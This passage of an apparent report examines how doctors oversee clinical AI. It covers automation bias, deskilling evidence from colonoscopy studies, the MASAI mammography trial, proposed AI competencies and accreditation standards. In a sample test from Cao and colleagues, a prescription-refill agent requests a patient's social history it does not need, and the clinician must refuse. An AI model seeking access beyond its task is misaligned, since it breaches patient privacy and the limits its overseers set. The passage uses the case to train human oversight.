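Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study made errors even though they were reading images. However, the suggestions they received were conclusions rather than marked spots to check.

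When AI fails to mark a cancer, the missing mark can suggest that the image is clear, and readers may overlook a cancer they would have found alone. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and had an artificially high share of AI errors, but it compared the same readers on the same images.

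Clinicians who check one case at a time cannot detect some AI failures. An outside evaluation found that about 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false alarms, but only after hospitals had adopted the model. Each doctor saw a handful of alerts and could not work out the model's accuracy from them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

These results suggest that adding AI to a doctor's work does more harm than good whenever the AI makes mistakes, but MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, suggests otherwise. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

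The trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard way, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the new one, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

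| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The redesigned workflow found more cancers with no more false alarms, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. That is about as good a result as a screening trial can produce in a few years.

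The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced between screenings, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Encouragingly, cancers that surfaced between screenings were somewhat less often invasive or large in the AI group.

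The Swedish result and the eye-tracking study are compatible. Suppose that software marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses 10. At the eye-tracking study's rates, radiologists would find about seven of those 10 without AI and about four with it. If the marks also help them find four more of the other 90, they find one more cancer overall. A trial of the whole programme would then show a gain, even though the women with the three cancers missed because of AI are worse off than they would have been without it.

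MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so its success can't be attributed to radiologists' skill at catching the software's errors. It had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show whether AI would do better without doctors. It does show that planted-error experiments poorly predict how a well-designed service will perform, because errors are rarer there and the most suspicious cases get a second reader. But the trial's radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, and the same arrangement might work less well with readers who had lost that ability or never had it.

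### Deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling

*AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) describes three ways AI use could damage clinical skills, using definitions from an article by Ke and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Deskilling is the erosion of an experienced clinician's skill through long reliance on AI. Mis-skilling is learning faulty reasoning by accepting AI's errors or biases as correct. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI did the mental work that would have built it.

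The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A deskilled endoscopist might need only some practice without the software. A mis-skilled resident has to find out which of their beliefs are wrong, and a never-skilled resident has no earlier skill to recover.

Cottingham (2026), in a feature for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes three causes of never-skilling that researchers have proposed: students do not practise reaching answers because AI supplies them, they do not learn when an output needs checking, and they stop monitoring their own reasoning, so they no longer notice when they are unsure. Each is credible, but Quinn acknowledges that the case for never-skilling rests mainly on theories of learning, with some early evidence from outside medicine.

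Deskilling predates recent AI tools. HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) quotes an article in *The Lancet* by the gastroenterologist Tyler Berzin, who sees signs of it in the automated reading of electrocardiograms. Few studies have measured deskilling directly. Natali (2025) notes that it is hard to measure because it is gradual, often imperceptible, and probably affects tacit knowledge most. The best attempts to measure it so far come from colonoscopy.

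### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Software that marks suspected growths on the screen can raise the rate. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it.

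*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and it turned on or off automatically according to the date. This let the researchers compare 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of about 28 years' experience.

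The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less motivated and less focused when working without them.

The study was observational, and the period after the software arrived differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Doctors find fewer growths when they are tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Both the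 workload and the mix of patients may therefore have changed. The later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised detection, but an observational study cannot adjust for unrecorded differences.

The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. By these figures, the women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections, although they did only about a quarter of the later examinations. With so few doctors, a run of good results before the software arrived could explain much of the fall.

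In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations in which the software was on. That is higher than the 22.4% with it off, but lower than the 28.4% before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had already lost skill. A heavier workload or different patients would produce the same pattern by lowering detection rates both with and without AI.

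The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. If they did lose skill, it was mostly in detecting less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian study was better suited to separating a lost skill from a temporary habit. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

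| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal of AI) |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal of AI) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, wears off after doctors stop using AI on other patients. Osmani had similarly questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months or had just changed their habits. A patient examined without AI gets the same examination in either case, but a changed habit is much easier to correct than a lost skill.

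The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden some deskilling. The results don't rule out a real decline among the experienced doctors either, since the confidence interval includes a fall of about a quarter in their odds of finding a polyp. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also held up, but ordinary learning could have masked a loss there too. Lasting deskilling among veteran endoscopists therefore looks less likely than the Polish study alone suggested, but a lapse of attention on days without AI remains quite possible.

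### Students who write first

Never-skilling is harder to study because the doctors who might suffer from it are still in training. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar et al., 2026) describes an early experiment at Yale. In it, 104 first-year students each interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note on the visit by themselves. Next, 47 volunteers received a note that an AI scribe had drafted from a recording of the visit, and wrote a second version using whatever they wanted from it.

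Senior students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which. Scores barely changed on nine of them, including the assessment and plan, where a student's reasoning shows most. For the chief complaint, the opening statement of why the patient came, the share of fully acceptable entries fell from 45% to 34%, and the share of unacceptable ones rose from 6% to 15%. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only 17% of the AI drafts gave in the chief complaint. Some students had evidently adopted the draft's shorter wording and left out the duration too.

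This is a mild result. More than half of the volunteers complained that the AI note left out important details, so they were reading it critically. Talwalkar and colleagues think that committing to their own judgement before seeing the AI's draft may have protected the students. They could not confirm this because no group started from the AI's note, as clinicians who use a scribe do. Most of the students also wrote good notes already. And we can't tell from a single note what happens to someone who uses a scribe from the first year onwards and seldom writes a note unaided.

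Longer studies exist, but their measures are less objective. Ong and colleagues describe one by Xin and colleagues, who surveyed 372 senior medical students over 12 months of hospital rotations in which they used diagnostic AI under senior doctors' supervision. Students who used it more later reported greater knowledge of AI, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues think supervision may explain why these students seemed to benefit when the students in Teng's study did not. However, the scores were self-reported, and the students in Hayden's study were poor judges of whether AI had helped them.

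Mis-skilling has the least direct evidence of the three. Teng's trial shows that students believe wrong explanations, but a belief counts as mis-skilling only if it persists in later cases without the AI. AI certainly can produce flawed teaching material. In a study that Sánchez cites, experts reviewed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases and judged 16% inadequate and another 28% partly deficient. Newer models presumably do better, but students may also check their output less.

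### Which skills oversight depends on

Losing a skill does not always harm patients. Ong and colleagues recall that when calculators arrived in schools, people feared children would forget how to do mathematics. Schools kept teaching the basics and moved on to harder reasoning, and the fears proved unfounded. The computer scientist Allan Tucker raised a similar argument about the Polish study, saying that if AI finds more disease overall, some people will ask why it matters that doctors find less without it.

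Ong and colleagues doubt that the comparison with calculators holds, because AI is involved in judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a doctor's expertise. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so nobody needs to know long division to supervise one. Medical AI is wrong often enough that hospitals keep a doctor to check it, and that doctor must keep the skills needed to do so.

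Those are fewer than the skills needed to do the whole job unaided. An endoscopist can judge whether a marked spot is an adenoma without being especially good at searching for one. But to find a growth the software did not mark, the endoscopist has to search the bowel as if the software were not there. Unaided search looks like one of the worst skills to lose among those AI could make redundant. It is also the skill that seemed to decline in Poland, and the one in which the British mammogram readers fell short when the AI missed a cancer.

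The same reasoning applies to written work. Doctors who stop writing notes may lose some fluency, which hardly matters, but if they no longer know what a complete note contains, they will not notice that the duration of a symptom is missing. In diagnosis, the essential skill is listing the possibilities independently, which Quinn fears some students will never learn to do. Hayden's weakest students gained the most from AI, and they were probably the least able to tell when it was wrong.

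Hospitals may also want to preserve more skills than oversight requires in case they lose access to the software. Catherine Menon, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, warns that a cyberattack could cause this suddenly. Doctors would then have to do the entire task themselves at normal speed, so a hospital that plans for outages needs some people who can still do that.

The skill that comes with experience may be the hardest to replace. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. Today's senior radiologists built that experience mostly by reading images without AI. A radiologist who starts now could read as many mammograms over a career but form an unaided opinion on very few of them. It is unclear whether that experience will protect as well against wrong suggestions.

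## Proposed AI competencies for doctors

Medical educators have to decide what good AI oversight involves before they can train or test doctors in it. They usually do this by writing competencies, which are abilities that a doctor must show in observable behaviour. An examiner has to watch a doctor demonstrate a competency, whereas a lecturer can cover AI in medicine without checking whether anyone has learned to do anything new.

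American residency programmes have worked this way for about 25 years. The ACGME, which accredits them, began with six competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, communication, learning from one's own practice, and working within a health system. These proved too broad for judging individual residents, so educators added milestones that describe progress in each. In 2013 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) defined 13 entrustable professional activities for new graduates. These are clinical tasks, such as handing a patient over to another doctor, that a graduate should be ready to do when residency begins.

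A testable competency specifies a task, the information the doctor has, an observable action, and a standard for doing it well enough. Many AI competencies lack most of these. A 2025 list for medical teachers on the AAMC website includes "Evaluate, assess, and appreciate the capabilities of AI tools". An examiner cannot observe appreciation, and the item doesn't specify which tools the teacher should evaluate or on what evidence. By contrast, Cao and colleagues turn their advice on checking AI drafts into an observable action, in which the clinician finds and corrects an invented reference or dose. An examiner could test this by planting a wrong dose in a draft. But the item sets no standard, so a clinician who distrusted every number in the draft would pass.

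### The AAMC's national set

The AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, published by late October 2026, is the nearest thing to a national list in the United States. It is meant to help learners at every stage of medical education develop the skills to use AI safely, effectively and responsibly.

On its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, the AAMC says doctors should share a foundation in the core concepts of AI, understand the ethical, legal and professional consequences of using it in care, and be able to use and evaluate it alongside other professions, data scientists and hospital leaders. Of these competencies, only evaluating AI is oversight, because a doctor could know how a neural network learns and what privacy law requires and still accept an AI's wrong diagnosis.

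The work began with a literature review. A volunteer working group, which the AAMC selected after an open call for self-nominations, then drafted and revised the competencies in a consensus exercise. A separate advisory committee reviewed the drafts. Next, the AAMC gathered comments from the wider medical education community through focus groups and a modified Delphi process. In a Delphi process, participants rate each draft item separately, see how the group responded, and rate it again, usually until opinions settle. This keeps one senior or talkative person from swaying the result. The AAMC also planned to add case studies and short scenarios to help schools adopt the competencies, and to use AI in developing and reviewing them. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity that funds health professionals' education, paid for part of the project.

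This method is good at finding out what informed people agree on, but it cannot show that doctors who meet the competencies catch more AI errors than doctors who do not. That would require comparing the two groups. Consensus also tends to favour items that nobody objects to, and a general item such as "evaluate AI critically" draws fewer objections than one that sets a numerical standard.

The AI competencies belong to a series whose earlier reports, on telehealth and patient safety, describe each skill at three levels: doctors entering residency, doctors entering practice, and experienced doctors who teach. These levels suit AI oversight less well than skills like running a quality improvement project, which a new resident rarely has to do alone. Residents and fellows already send more than a quarter of the questions that OpenEvidence receives from physicians, and inexperienced readers are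 the most likely to follow wrong advice. If a list left the hardest checking to the later levels, doctors would learn it after the years when they needed it most.

A related AAMC document, the *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), comes from an international committee that the association convened with four other education bodies. It gives medical students recommendations in 12 areas, from ethics to admissions. Its items on checking AI say students should practise "critically evaluating AI-generated outputs for accuracy, bias, completeness, and relevance" and verify content against authoritative sources before using it. Students should also document which tool they used, what they entered and how they verified the output. Documentation is the easiest of these to test, since a teacher can ask to see the record. However, most of the advice concerns studying with AI, where a missed error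 lowers a student's marks but does not harm a patient.

### How the other lists compare

Educators had been proposing AI competencies for several years before the AAMC finished. Russell and colleagues published an influential early set, *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*, in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. *BYO AI*, a presentation by Lozovatsky and Sitapati on training residents, lists the set's six areas: the basics of AI, clinical encounters that use AI, social and ethical issues, evaluating AI on the evidence, effects on workflow, and learning from practice to use AI better.

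*What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, gathered the AI competencies proposed for medical students up to July 2025. The reviewers selected 54 studies from 22 countries out of 4,071 records. They broke the recommendations into 564 statements and grouped these into seven domains: ethics, law and regulation, professionalism, clinical applications, critical appraisal of AI output, research and innovation, and the theory of AI. The domains contain 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives. Much of this would fit under Russell's headings, so the later lists have mostly added detail.

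Critical appraisal of AI output was among the most common topics, along with ethics and law and the foundations of AI. But most of the sources were editorials and opinion pieces, so a topic's frequency shows that many educators think it important. That is weaker evidence than a finding that doctors who lack the skill make more mistakes. A school that tried to teach 170 objectives would also have to drop other material or cover each objective very thinly.

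*AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles on teaching AI in American medical programmes. It sorted the content using Bloom's taxonomy, which divides learning into knowledge, practical skills and attitudes, and found that attitudes were consistently neglected. By attitudes it means adjusting trust in AI, recognising automation bias, and staying empathetic when a machine is part of the visit. It also found that most training came in short bursts without later reinforcement and concentrated on specialties such as radiology and ophthalmology. General practitioners and internists, who may soon rely on AI for many kinds of decision, had no comprehensive model to follow.

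Only one reviewer screened the articles, and the larger review found enough on professionalism to make it a separate domain. The neglect of attitudes may therefore partly reflect how each team sorted its material. McGrath and colleagues are right, though, that knowing about automation bias differs from resisting it. The Pakistani physicians in the trial with planted errors had all taken a course on AI.

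McGrath and colleagues propose that clinicians assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, which requires learning where each tool tends to fail. They also want clinicians' doubts to be up to date, because students who are still taught that language models merely repeat probable words will distrust current models for the wrong reason and may override them when they are right. In their plan, students learn about automation bias before they see patients and later appraise AI tools on ward rounds. Residents practise verifying output in their own specialty, and practising doctors learn to select and oversee tools. Teachers have to learn too, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that some junior faculty avoid the subject because they fear their students will outpace them.

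Cao and colleagues organise their competencies by role instead of by stage of training. Their first tier, safe use, is for every clinician and includes writing prompts, checking output, supervising AI agents, protecting privacy and telling patients when AI is involved. The second tier, evaluation, covers a system's error rates, its performance in different groups of patients and the explanations it offers. The third, governance, is for clinicians who set hospital policy or oversee a system from its introduction to its retirement. In one scenario, an AI that summarises patients' stays falls below an agreed accuracy of 95% because the hospital has updated its note template. The clinician in charge restores the previous version of the AI or, if that is impossible, switches the AI off.

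The proposed competencies cover AI agents more fully than earlier lists did. In one sample test, an agent handling a prescription refill requests the patient's social history, which it does not need, and the clinician has to notice and refuse. This is a new kind of oversight because the problem is that the agent requests too much access, not that it has written anything wrong.

The tiers keep training manageable because only the first is meant for the whole workforce. But Cao and colleagues place the interpretation of sensitivity and specificity in the second tier, for a smaller group of expert users and leaders, and doctors in ordinary clinics need this skill too. In the retinal screening example, a doctor who could not work out the chance that a positive result was correct would misjudge most positives in the clinic where few people had the disease. An expert user could calculate that chance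 once for the whole clinic, but somebody would have to make sure every doctor knew it.

| Proposal | Intended for | Covers oversight as distinct from AI knowledge? | Covers assessment? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC national set | Medical students to experienced doctors | Yes, aims include evaluating AI | Series is meant to guide feedback during training | No |
| *What the AI era doctor should know* | Medical students | Yes, one domain of seven | No, left to later work | No |
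| Cao and colleagues | All clinicians, with higher tiers for experts and leaders | Yes, in all three tiers | Yes, sample actions to observe | No |
| McGrath and colleagues | Medical students to practising doctors | Yes, as both a skill and an attitude | Only in outline | No |
| Russell and colleagues | Health professionals | Partly, mainly in the area on evaluating AI | No | No |

Academics who propose competencies cannot require anyone to adopt them. The AAMC has more influence because its members run the medical schools and it co-sponsors the LCME, but schools are still free to ignore its competencies. Schools would have to teach them if the LCME wrote them into its accreditation standards, and students would have to learn them if the licensing examination tested them. The AAMC made alignment with accreditation standards one of the project's aims.

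### Rewriting a vague item

McGrath and colleagues include an item that gets close to the heart of oversight: "Developing a balanced perspective on AI capabilities", so as to avoid both excessive reliance and unwarranted scepticism. As it stands, the only way to assess it is to ask doctors whether their perspective is balanced, and most will say yes. An observable version might read:

> The resident reviews 40 AI-drafted medication lists for patients going home, using each patient's record and without knowing how many lists are wrong. The resident corrects at least 8 of the 10 lists that contain a serious error and leaves at least 29 of the 30 sound lists unchanged.

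To pass, a resident needs an error detection rate of at least 80% and a wrongful override rate of at most 3.3%. A resident who trusts everything fails the first requirement because they correct none of the errors, and one who changes every list fails the second. None of the sample actions that Cao and colleagues give for ordinary clinicians measures wrongful overrides, so an examiner who used only those actions would reward residents for being suspicious of the AI.

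The pass mark also has to suit the tool. If all mistakes did equal harm, then by the break-even formula given earlier, a resident who only just met this standard would improve the results of an AI system that was less than 96% accurate and worsen those of a more accurate one. The mark may also be unrealistic. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment, though grading a mammogram is harder and more subjective than checking a medication list. Somebody would need to try the exercise on good practising doctors before failing any residents with it. With only ten errors in the exercise, a resident who catches 60% of errors in the long run would still find at least eight about one time in six, by luck.

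The rewritten item is narrower than the original. It does not measure how well the resident explains the AI's part in a decision to a worried patient, or whether the resident would check as carefully at the end of a night shift with no examiner present.

### Tsuei's objections

Tsuei (2026), a family physician at the University of British Columbia, raises that narrowing as one of the problems in the editorial *AI Competency*. Critics of competency-based education have long complained that examiners end up testing what is easy to measure. Tsuei applies this to AI, using the example of trainees who do not understand that a model's performance can change over time. They might pass a test on today's version and then rely on the tool just as much after its performance has declined. An examiner could test for this by showing trainees figures for a tool's falling accuracy and seeing whether they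 check its output more, but few doctors ever see such figures in practice.

Competencies also go out of date. Tsuei asks whether educators should review them at fixed intervals or only when there are signs of need, but does not decide. The editorial cites a study by Hsieh and colleagues in which better instructions improved language models' answers, but helped more advanced models less. Writing prompts is the first skill in Cao's first tier, and McGrath and colleagues would start teaching it before students see patients, but it may be the first skill on either list that doctors no longer need. Checking output should remain useful for longer, although the errors doctors look for will change as models stop making their current mistakes.

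Hospitals differ, so a doctor may have to demonstrate the same competency in different ways at each one. Teachers also need a reason to watch trainees and give them feedback. If AI speeds up the work and managers respond by scheduling more patients, teachers will have less time for this.

Tsuei thinks that choosing the right tool will matter more as prompting matters less, and ranks this skill as the most advanced AI competency. It is also the hardest to teach, because doctors must know how each tool performs for particular patients and specialties. Medical teachers mostly lack the expertise to produce this performance data. Developers in the United States have little incentive to publish it, and Tsuei notes that entire columns are sometimes missing from the Food and Drug Administration's database. European law is stricter, requiring that the data used to train and test AI systems be relevant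 and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An American doctor might use European results for similar patients, but with some caution because the health systems differ.

Tsuei's more ambitious suggestion is that educators train doctors to ask for performance figures before using any tool. Competition among sellers and doctors' fear of being sued over a bad choice would then lead to the figures being produced. This seems optimistic, since doctors have adopted OpenEvidence without such figures. Hospitals usually choose the tools inside the health record, and they may have enough buying power to insist on figures, so this competency is more useful for the people on their purchasing committees than for every resident.

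### Lists before tests

Supporters of the present effort can reply that educators must agree on what a test should measure before they can share one. Tsuei describes the usual order, in which educators list the competencies, design training to fit them, choose assessment methods and then set pass levels. Most work on AI is still at the first step. Agreement also matters because doctors move between institutions. If a school in Ohio tests prompt writing and one in Texas tests error detection, a residency programme that takes graduates from both learns little from either result. The AAMC makes a similar case for national coordination, which it hopes will give learners and teachers consistent expectations. It accepts that tests must follow, and has said elsewhere that educators should develop standard scoring guides and practical scenarios for judging how learners use and appraise AI.

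The reply is reasonable, but it does not justify finishing the whole list before testing any of it. Trying to write a test for an item is a good way to find out whether it is too vague, as with the "balanced perspective" above. Nearly every list since 2023 includes the ability to judge whether an AI output is right. Educators could develop a shared test of that ability now, while they still disagree about how much machine learning theory a surgeon needs.

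More competency lists are coming. In November, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies and the American Academy of Nursing (2026) launched Upskill for Health, with $10 million from Google's philanthropic arm. The programme will fund at least ten coalitions of nurses, doctors, patients and health systems to redesign care and training around AI, and some will then test their designs in practice. The organisers have already written an AI readiness framework for clinicians, teams and health systems. They expect the programme to take three years and end with a national framework.

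## What medical schools and residencies teach and are required to teach

Many medical schools began teaching AI before educators had agreed on what students should learn. The AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) reports that the share of schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% to 77% in one year. In *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026), only 31.6% of students said they had come across AI in their curriculum, although 88.7% had used ChatGPT. The two surveys seem to conflict mainly because one counted schools and the other students.

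### Schools that offer AI teaching and students who get it

The AAMC ran its survey with the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM) and asked each school whether its curriculum covered AI. A school with one optional lecture could answer yes. The survey also recorded whether the teaching was required, which gives a better idea of what an ordinary student would meet:

| Share of schools that responded | 2022–23 (166 schools) | 2023–24 (182 schools) |
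|---|---|---|
| AI anywhere in the curriculum | 53% | 77% |
| AI in the required curriculum | 37% | 59% |

Required teaching was mostly introductory. Sixty schools reported required teaching on basic AI concepts and 57 on AI's social, ethical and legal aspects, but only 41 on AI in the delivery of care, the topic closest to oversight. Those 41 are 23% of the schools that returned the survey. The true share is probably higher, because every question was optional and fewer than half of the schools answered this one. The published results do not include teaching hours or show whether schools tested their students.

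Xu and colleagues surveyed 177 students at 14 schools between late August and early December 2024. If one of those schools had 600 students and taught an AI elective to 20 of them, it would count fully toward the AAMC's 77%, but the other 580 students could truthfully report no AI teaching.

Electives do not explain the whole gap, since 59% of schools had required teaching. Timing probably explains some of the rest. Of the 177 students, 51 were in their first year, and some had started only weeks earlier. If none of the first-year students had yet had any AI teaching, the share among the other students was 44%. Older students may have finished the relevant part of the course before their school added AI to it, or may have forgotten a single lecture.

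The student survey also has a weak sample. Only 14 of the 188 schools that Xu and colleagues contacted agreed to circulate it, and about 2.3% of the students at those schools responded. Students who liked ChatGPT were probably more likely to take part, which would inflate the 88.7%, and that figure includes anyone who had tried it even once. The 31.6% covers more than "formal AI teaching" because the question was about "AI integration or education". A student whose lecturer used AI to write quiz questions might have said yes.

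Surveys in other countries have found a similar gap between use and teaching. *Readiness and Perception Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Undergraduate Medical Students* reports that 238 of 310 students in India had used AI for their studies in the past year, and 63 of them had received formal training. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that 82% of respondents in Saudi Arabia used language models to clarify medical topics and 18% had attended a workshop on them, though it is unclear from that figure how many were offered one.

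All these numbers need updating. The 77% figure is for the year that ended in mid-2024, before most of the growth in doctors' own use of AI. The AAMC collected schools' 2025–26 answers until 16 October 2026, and the new figures will probably be higher.

### Practice, access and teachers

Students often use AI without checking it. Nearly half of the ChatGPT users in Xu's survey cross-checked its answers half the time or less. About 43% had used it to generate possible diagnoses, and 21% to help write clinical notes. Xu and colleagues worry about patients' confidentiality. However, 19 of the 33 students who used it for notes were in their first two years, when many notes are about actors playing patients or written cases.

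Students who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or advanced had 2.3 times the odds of cross-checking frequently (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.97). This is mildly encouraging for teaching the subject, but the students rated both their own understanding and habits, and careful students may have read more about AI. Students who check often may still miss errors.

Students need access to AI tools to practise using them, but only 30% of schools in the AAMC survey gave students secure access to one, and 47% had a policy on appropriate use. Even where a policy exists, students may not know about it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey answered by 36 students and 13 residents, 92% did not know or were unsure what their medical school's AI policy was, and 94% did not know or were unsure about the policy of the health system where they worked. The survey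 is small, and only about one in seven of those eligible responded, but it is one of the few to include residents.

Schools also need people who can teach the subject. Stanford created the post of director of medical education in artificial intelligence for Jonathan Chen, who guides its teaching of AI to students. He told the AAMC that the position had not existed three months earlier. AACOM's *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME* reports that 48.5% of the 715 osteopathic faculty members surveyed in 2025 intended to bring AI into their teaching within a year. More than six in ten already used AI every week, so some were using it themselves without intending to bring it into their teaching within that time.

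At the AAMC's annual meeting on 7 November 2026, Robert Wachter, the medical educator Marc Triola and the AI expert Karan Singhal urged schools to quickly change what they teach and how they teach it. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) summarises their advice as focusing on physicians' unique human skills. Those skills could include overseeing AI, but a school could equally take the advice as a reason to spend more time on bedside manner.

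### What medical schools will have to show

From 1 July 2027, the LCME's accreditation standards will require MD schools to teach the use of AI. The patient care element of the new standards, *Functions and Structure* (2026), says schools must give students teaching and practical experience in "understanding the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" and other new technologies, both for diagnosing patients and for managing their care. The 2025–26 standards did not explicitly include AI.

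The draft that the LCME (2025) released for comment required schools to teach "the appropriate use" of AI, but the LCME weakened this to "understanding" that use in the final text. The change may have spared schools a practical problem, since most did not give students an AI tool to use. It also means that teachers have to infer a student's understanding instead of watching the student use AI.

How much the requirement demands depends partly on the evidence a school must submit. On the form that the LCME (2026) has prepared for visits under the new standards, a school lists up to three main learning objectives on the principles of appropriate AI use, with the type of assessment for each. The form does not ask how many hours the teaching takes or how many students met the objectives. Two schools could therefore fill it in like this:

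| | Learning objective | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| School A | Describe the benefits and limits of AI in diagnosis | Multiple-choice questions |
| School B | Find and correct errors in an AI-drafted discharge summary | A teacher observes each student in a simulation |

Both schools have answered the question. The visiting team could still question School A further, and schools must report on the form any deficiencies they have found in their AI teaching. But a school is unlikely to discover that its students miss errors if it never tests them on this.

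The same form requires more detail about evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on the best available research. Schools must list objectives for both its principles and its application, and name the courses or hospital placements in which students learn each one. They must also report how many students agree that the curriculum prepares them to use it. The patient care section contains no similar question for students about AI.

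Another element of the new standards, on self-directed learning, does not mention AI but could do more for oversight. Students must learn to find information, appraise its credibility and recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The school must describe an exercise early in the course in which students do this themselves and a teacher gives feedback on each skill. Students would be practising part of AI oversight if they used OpenEvidence for the exercise and the teacher examined how they had judged its answers. However, a school can also meet the requirement with textbooks and journal articles, and an AI tool's answer can be wrong even when it cites a credible source.

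Schools that want to go further can commit themselves through the LCME's general rules on assessment. Each school writes its own programme objectives, in terms that let it assess students' progress, and must ensure that all students achieve them. Its assessment methods must include direct observation. If a school adopted error detection as an objective, perhaps from the AAMC's competencies, it would have to show the LCME that it assesses students on this skill. But a school can avoid that obligation by writing a vaguer objective.

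The AI wording looks settled for now. The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), a draft of the following year's standards, repeats it unchanged, and the comment period for that part has closed. The requirement will affect schools at different times because the LCME tells them to follow the version for the year of their review. Visits are about eight years apart, so a school visited in early 2027 might not have a full visit under the AI requirement until about 2035.

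### What residencies would have to show

Residency matters more for oversight because residents act on AI output when they treat patients. The proposed revision of the ACGME's common requirements, which apply to every specialty, mentions AI twice, both times as an example in brackets.

The ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) mentions AI in two requirements. Under requirement 4.3, on professionalism, a programme would have to teach and assess professionalism and ethical conduct, "including in the use of technology (e.g., artificial intelligence)". Under 4.9, on systems-based practice (working well within a health system), it would have to teach and assess how residents understand and use the system's resources, including "existing and emerging technologies (e.g., artificial intelligence)".

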